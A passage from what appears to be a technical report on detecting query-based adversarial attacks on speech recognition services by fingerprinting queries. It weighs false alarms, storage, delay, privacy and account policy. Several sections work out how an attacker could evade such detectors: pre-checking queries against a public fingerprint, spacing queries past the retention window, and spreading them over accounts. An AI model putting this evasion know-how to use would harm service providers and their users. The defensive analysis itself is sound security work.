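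Keeping part of the detector secret would help more than avoiding a neural network. Guo and colleagues' method has no secret part, so anyone who knows its settings can compute the same fingerprints and check queries before sending them. A secret hash of peak pairs, as in an audio version of Blacklight, would prevent this. An attacker who didn't know which pairs the detector kept would have to disturb a large share of all pairs, which would probably make the disturbance louder or the answers to the queries less useful. The hash wouldn't help against a change that moves every peak at once, such as a shift in pitch, so the fingerprint would also have to tolerate such changes.

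## Ordinary users and deployed services: false alarms, cost and privacy

Guo and colleagues assume that ordinary customers almost never repeat a query and that harmless queries have little in common with each other. Nobody has published a test of these assumptions on a speech service's traffic. The best measurements of false alarms come from studies of images, and studies of voice assistants show how often people repeat themselves.

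### False alarms on similar pictures

*Blacklight* tested its image detector on harmless pictures that naturally resemble each other. These were 80,000 Flickr search results for each of 20 labels, such as "teapot" and "snail", and still frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 celebrities. For comparison, it also tested the detector on a million random ImageNet photographs without clearing the detector's memory, and tested a perceptual hash called dhash on the Flickr pictures and the video frames.

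| Harmless pictures | Flagged by Blacklight | Flagged by dhash |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet photographs | 0.37% | Not given |
| Flickr photographs with the same label | 0.37% | Over 10% |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 1.74% | 67% |

The Flickr figure is an average across labels, whose individual rates ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". A customer who sends many pictures of one kind may therefore have a false alarm rate far above the average.

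The team removed exact copies before these tests. An average Flickr label had about 1,000 copies among its 80,000 pictures, and the video set had 33,227 among its 587,137 frames. Blacklight flags any exact copy of a stored picture, so leaving them in would have raised the false-positive rate to about 1.7% on Flickr and 7% on video. Those rates are more realistic for a service whose customers often send the same file twice.

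A perceptual hash is a compact summary of a picture, used to find altered copies, for instance in copyright disputes. Because it has to match a picture even after large changes, it also matches two photographs of the same object or two frames of the same video. Blacklight's rounding involves the same trade-off between detection and false alarms. As the rounding step grows from 1 to 50 brightness levels, the detector flags many more attack queries. Beyond 50, detection improves little for most attacks. Near 100, the false-positive rate rises above 0.1%, because only three rounded values are left and unrelated pictures share more fragments by chance.

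A fixed camera is a harder case than a celebrity video. Lee and colleagues ran Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences, each of 50 successive stills from a camera feed. With its recommended settings, it flagged all 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. The gap between these results and the 1.74% is smaller than it looks, because one flagged picture is presumably enough to flag a sequence. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1.74% per picture would flag 58% of such sequences, and 6% per picture would flag about 96%.

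Lee and colleagues then adjusted Blacklight's settings to make it more accurate overall. This eliminated the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences in one test and 41 in the other. Their own detector avoided this trade-off because it also checks whether the model's scores drift.

### Saying the same words again

People often repeat themselves to voice assistants. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Amazon Echo speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. They added a recorder that started whenever the speaker was activated and kept running for ten seconds after each exchange, so they could count failures that don't appear in Amazon's logs.

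The participants made 2,552 requests, about six per home per day, and 632 of them failed. Many of these failures were retries of an earlier request, so grouping each original failure with its retries gives 346 separate problems. People retried after 238 of these, and at least twice after 88. The 446 retries made up 17% of all requests. Participants most often dealt with an error by repeating the request, which they did 373 times.

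Older adults tend to have more trouble with voice assistants than other users, so the rate may be lower among other groups, though they have the same habit. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) describes Alexa customers whose request for the band Imagine Dragons is transcribed as "maj and dragons". Some give up or ask for something else, while others repeat the request more clearly. Users behave similarly in typed conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations with AI systems, found that users reworded or otherwise varied their request in 22.3% of the conversations that ran into difficulty.

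Guo and colleagues' assumption is therefore wrong about words, but it may hold for recordings. Someone who repeats "play Imagine Dragons" changes the pitch, timing and emphasis, especially when trying to speak more clearly. Two attempts can easily differ by half a semitone, which is enough to prevent a match, so a fingerprint based on spectral peaks should rarely match them.

Some people also change the words. One participant in the study by Mahmood and colleagues tried to silence a reminder with "I took my medicine", "Yes, I took my medicine" and "Cancel medicine", but only "Cancel the alert" worked.

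Neural fingerprints are more likely to cause a false alarm when a user repeats a command, because some of them tolerate changes in pitch and speed. The same tolerance might help detect an attack like SMACK. Choosing between the two kinds of fingerprint requires knowing how similar each kind is across two recordings of the same person saying the same command, and nobody appears to have measured this. Recording 100 people saying each of ten commands twice would give a first estimate.

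Repetition is a bigger problem for text, because a retyped request often keeps most of its words. The text version of Blacklight raised few false alarms, but its test used film reviews, which people don't usually resubmit with small changes.

### Sending the same recording again

Other ordinary uses repeat the sound itself. A television advert reaches many voice assistants at once. A company that transcribes its phone calls submits the same recorded greeting again and again. Customers upload a file twice, and developers test their software with the same sample recording. How often each of these happens on a real service is unknown.

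Whether repeated uploads cause false alarms depends on the detector's rule. Suppose again that unrelated recordings have a similarity of 0.1, that the memory is full at 75 queries, and that the threshold is 0.2074, the one Guo and colleagues set for speech. If a customer uploads a file twice, the second upload matches one stored query perfectly, and the mean similarity is 0.11, which is too low to raise an alarm. If a test program sends one file repeatedly, the mean exceeds the threshold once nine copies are in memory.

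Phone greetings are less clear-cut. If a greeting takes up a share g of each call, and the calls are equally long, two calls have a similarity of about

s = g + 0.1 · (1 − g)

With a 20-second greeting, s is 0.16 for five-minute calls and 0.40 for one-minute calls. It reaches the threshold when the calls are about 2 minutes 50 seconds long. A company whose calls are shorter than that would set off the alarm constantly, even if no two callers said the same thing.

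The table compares Guo and colleagues' rule, which keeps a separate memory for each account, with a rule like Blacklight's that looks for one match among all customers' queries. The entries are inferences from the two rules, assuming a fingerprint based on peaks.

| Harmless use | Average over one account's queries | One match among all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Person repeats a misheard command | Probably no alarm | Probably no alarm |
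| Customer uploads a file twice | No alarm | Alarm |
| Test program sends one file many times | Alarm | Alarm |
| Short calls begin with the same greeting | Alarm | Alarm if the greeting fills enough of the call |
| Many devices hear the same advert | No alarm | Alarm |

When a service receives an exact copy of an earlier recording, it can return the earlier transcript, which gives an attacker no new information. The service would need to store the transcript and a short hash of each file. This would prevent false alarms from repeated uploads and most software tests, but not from phone greetings or adverts, where the recordings are similar but not identical.

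### How Amazon matches recordings from different homes

Amazon has used audio fingerprints to compare customers' recordings since at least 2018. When someone on television says "Alexa", many Echo speakers wake up and send what they hear to Amazon's servers. The company wants to ignore these requests. A patent by Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues (2017), *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system*, describes how this can work:

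1. Devices in two homes hear the same broadcast and send their recordings to the service.
2. The service starts to transcribe each recording and computes its fingerprint at the same time.
3. It compares the fingerprint with those of recent recordings, for example the last 100 or those from the last few seconds, and with stored fingerprints of known broadcasts.
4. If two recordings match and came from different accounts at nearly the same time, it stops transcribing them and sends both devices back to waiting for the word "Alexa".
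5. It stores the fingerprint so that it can ignore the same broadcast later.

The patent's example uses Haitsma and Kalker's fingerprint with their original settings. Amazon scientist Mike Rodehorst, one of the inventors, confirmed in a VentureBeat article that the company's method builds on theirs. Amazon fingerprints its own adverts in advance, as Popular Science's *An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking* explains. Echo speakers also store a small set of these fingerprints so that, ideally, the adverts don't wake them at all.

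When Amazon doesn't expect a broadcast, its servers have to look for matching recordings as they arrive. According to VentureBeat, they compare each request with a fraction of the others made around the same time, and check it more closely if it matches requests from at least two other customers. The servers need more audio to match noisy recordings. Fortune (2018) reported Amazon's claim that this keeps 80% to 90% of devices from responding.

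This is good evidence that a large speech service can compare fingerprints across accounts in real time. The recordings are also harder to match than most attack queries, because each has passed through a television's loudspeaker, a different room and a microphone. An attacker who uploads files avoids that distortion. However, Amazon's figure counts devices that stayed quiet, and the company does not report how many real requests it ignored by mistake.

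The system is also evidence that a fingerprint can distinguish the same recording from the same words spoken by different people. Alexa has so many customers that different people must often ask for the weather at the same moment. If the fingerprint confused their voices, Alexa would keep ignoring real requests. Rosen and colleagues consider it very unlikely that two people would give the same command at the same time with the same background noise. The patent compares recordings from different accounts, so it doesn't show what happens when one person repeats a command in the same room.

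Silence also makes fingerprinting less reliable. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, its instructions for advertisers, Amazon asks for three seconds of distinguishable sound on each side of the word "Alexa" and warns that the process is unreliable if an advert begins with that word. Many voice commands last less than three seconds, so they may contain too little sound for a reliable match.

Amazon treats matching queries from different accounts as a sign of a harmless broadcast, while Blacklight treats them as a sign of an attack. A shared query memory for voice assistants would have to tell the two apart, or every popular advert would look like a huge attack. Timing should help, because an advert sends the same audio to thousands of accounts within seconds, while an attacker has to wait for each answer before choosing the next change.

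The service can stop transcribing in both cases, so that the advert gets no reply and the attacker gets no information. Amazon's system might therefore hinder an attacker who spreads similar queries over several accounts, but only if the queries arrive close together.

Amazon describes the system as a way to ignore broadcasts and doesn't say whether it also uses the system to look for attacks. Published attacks provide some indirect evidence about other services. Occam succeeded against five commercial services in 2021, even though it sent thousands of similar queries. If any of those services was checking for near-duplicate queries, the check didn't stop the attack. They may have added such checks since.

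### Storage and delay

A query memory needs little storage. A Blacklight fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, and *Blacklight* puts the total for a million queries at about 2 gigabytes. Haitsma and Kalker's fingerprint grows with the length of the recording, at about 345 bytes per second, so a million ten-second recordings would need about 3.5 gigabytes, compared with 320 gigabytes for the uncompressed audio.

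The delay depends mainly on how the detector searches its memory. Blacklight looks up each hash in a table, so a search takes about the same time however many queries it has stored. With a million fingerprints in memory, it took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a small picture on an ordinary processor, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues' detector compares each query with every stored one. With a million stored, this took 12 seconds, but it would be much faster in normal use, when the detector searches only one account's queries.

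Large inputs take longer because Blacklight spends 99% of its time computing hashes. For an ImageNet picture, it took about 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor and 20 milliseconds on a graphics card. Such a picture contains about 150,000 numbers, as many as nine seconds of sound. Hashing a fragment at every sample of a ten-second recording would therefore take around 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor. Starting a fragment only every few values is faster and made little difference for pictures, but with sound, a short delay in the recording could then make all the fragments start in different places. Hashing pairs of spectral peaks is a better way to save time, since a short recording has far fewer pairs than samples.

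The extra test on the model's scores also takes little memory and time. Lee and colleagues' detector used at most about 25 megabytes of memory and took 2 to 5 milliseconds per query. It saves space with Bloom filters, compact tables that show whether an item has probably occurred before. A speech service could avoid most of the delay by computing the fingerprint while it transcribes, as in Amazon's patent, and holding back the transcript until the check finishes.

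### Keeping fingerprints of people's speech

A query memory is a record of what customers have said, even if it contains no playable sound. Amazon says it processes and stores Alexa requests in its cloud, so fingerprints would add little to what it already keeps. For a provider that deletes recordings as soon as it has transcribed them, the fingerprints would be a new kind of record.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Network security counts as a legitimate interest, which could justify a short-lived query memory, but a fingerprint stored under a customer's account is still personal data. Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify people. A detector doesn't need to identify anyone, but some neural fingerprints partly encode the speaker's voice, so the company would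 have to make sure that nobody uses them to identify speakers.

A small fingerprint can still pose a privacy risk. Haitsma and Kalker's fingerprint uses about 2,760 bits per second, and some speech codecs produce intelligible speech from 2,400. This doesn't show that anyone could recover the words from the fingerprint, but its size alone doesn't rule it out. A simpler risk is that anyone with the stored fingerprints and a copy of a recording can check whether a particular customer submitted it. Hashing the fingerprints with a secret key would prevent this, as long as the key doesn't leak with them.

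Deleting fingerprints sooner protects customers but also helps patient attackers. Suppose a detector keeps each account's queries for a fixed time and raises an alarm at the 22nd near-duplicate. An attacker with one account can then send 21 queries, wait until the service has deleted them, and send 21 more. The whole attack takes roughly this long:

| Attack | Queries | Fingerprints kept for an hour | Fingerprints kept for a day |
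|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomSound, untargeted | 300 | 14 hours | 2 weeks |
| Occam | 30,000 | 2 months | 4 years |

Extra accounts shorten these times in proportion. With ten accounts, Occam would take about five months even if the service kept fingerprints for a day. A memory shared by all customers prevents this, but then the service has to search one customer's data to check another's. It also has to keep the secret key and the fingerprints where many of its servers can reach them.

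Storing a fixed number of queries, as Guo and colleagues do, keeps data for very different lengths of time. At six requests a day, a home in the study by Mahmood and colleagues would take more than 12 days to fill a memory of 75 queries, while a busy call centre might fill it in a minute. Customers who use the service least would therefore have their data stored the longest, and an attacker could push old queries out almost at once. Adding a time limit would solve the first problem, and a larger memory for busy accounts would reduce the second.

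### Closing an account or refusing a query

A false alarm does more harm if the service closes the account than if it only refuses the query. If a detector flagged 0.1% of harmless queries and false alarms were spread evenly among customers, a household that makes six requests a day would have a 17% chance of losing its account within a month and an 89% chance within a year. If the service only refused flagged queries, the same household would have one request refused every five or six months on average.

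Guo and colleagues propose blocking the account or warning the user. They argue that opening new accounts is a burden for an attacker, because many providers ask for a phone number, a credit card or an identity document. The *Blacklight* team expect determined attackers to have plenty of accounts, so their detector rejects flagged queries instead of blocking accounts.

Refusing flagged queries stops an attack only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries. Blacklight flags over 96% of the queries in nearly all the attacks its designers tried, so the attacker gets few answers. Guo and colleagues' detector checks only once every 75 queries, so an attacker would still get 74 answers out of 75 if the service refused only the query that raised the alarm. To prevent this, the detector would have to check every query, or the service would have to refuse all queries from the account for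 a while.

*Blacklight* also considers sending attackers misleading answers, but rejects the idea because it takes more computation and record-keeping, and the service might accidentally give away a correct answer. In speech recognition, another problem is that a doctor dictating a note would notice a refused query, but may not notice a deliberately wrong transcript.

Refusals can also lead to more false alarms. People who get no answer from a voice assistant usually try again, and if the first attempt looked suspicious, the next may too. Instead of refusing, a voice assistant could ask the person to confirm the command on their phone, and a transcription service could delay its answer. A delay would hardly bother someone who uploaded a single file, but it would slow an attack that needs thousands of answers in sequence.

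A service could combine these responses by refusing flagged queries at first and considering closure only after several alarms. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.1% of queries, the household with six requests a day would have about a one in 700,000 chance of five alarms in a month. In practice, false alarms aren't independent. The company with the recorded greeting could produce hundreds in a day, as many as an attacker.

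Counting alarms can't distinguish these two customers, so someone would have to listen to the recordings before closing the account. A service that stores only fingerprints would no longer have the recordings, so it would need to keep the audio of flagged queries until the review was over and tell its customers that it does.
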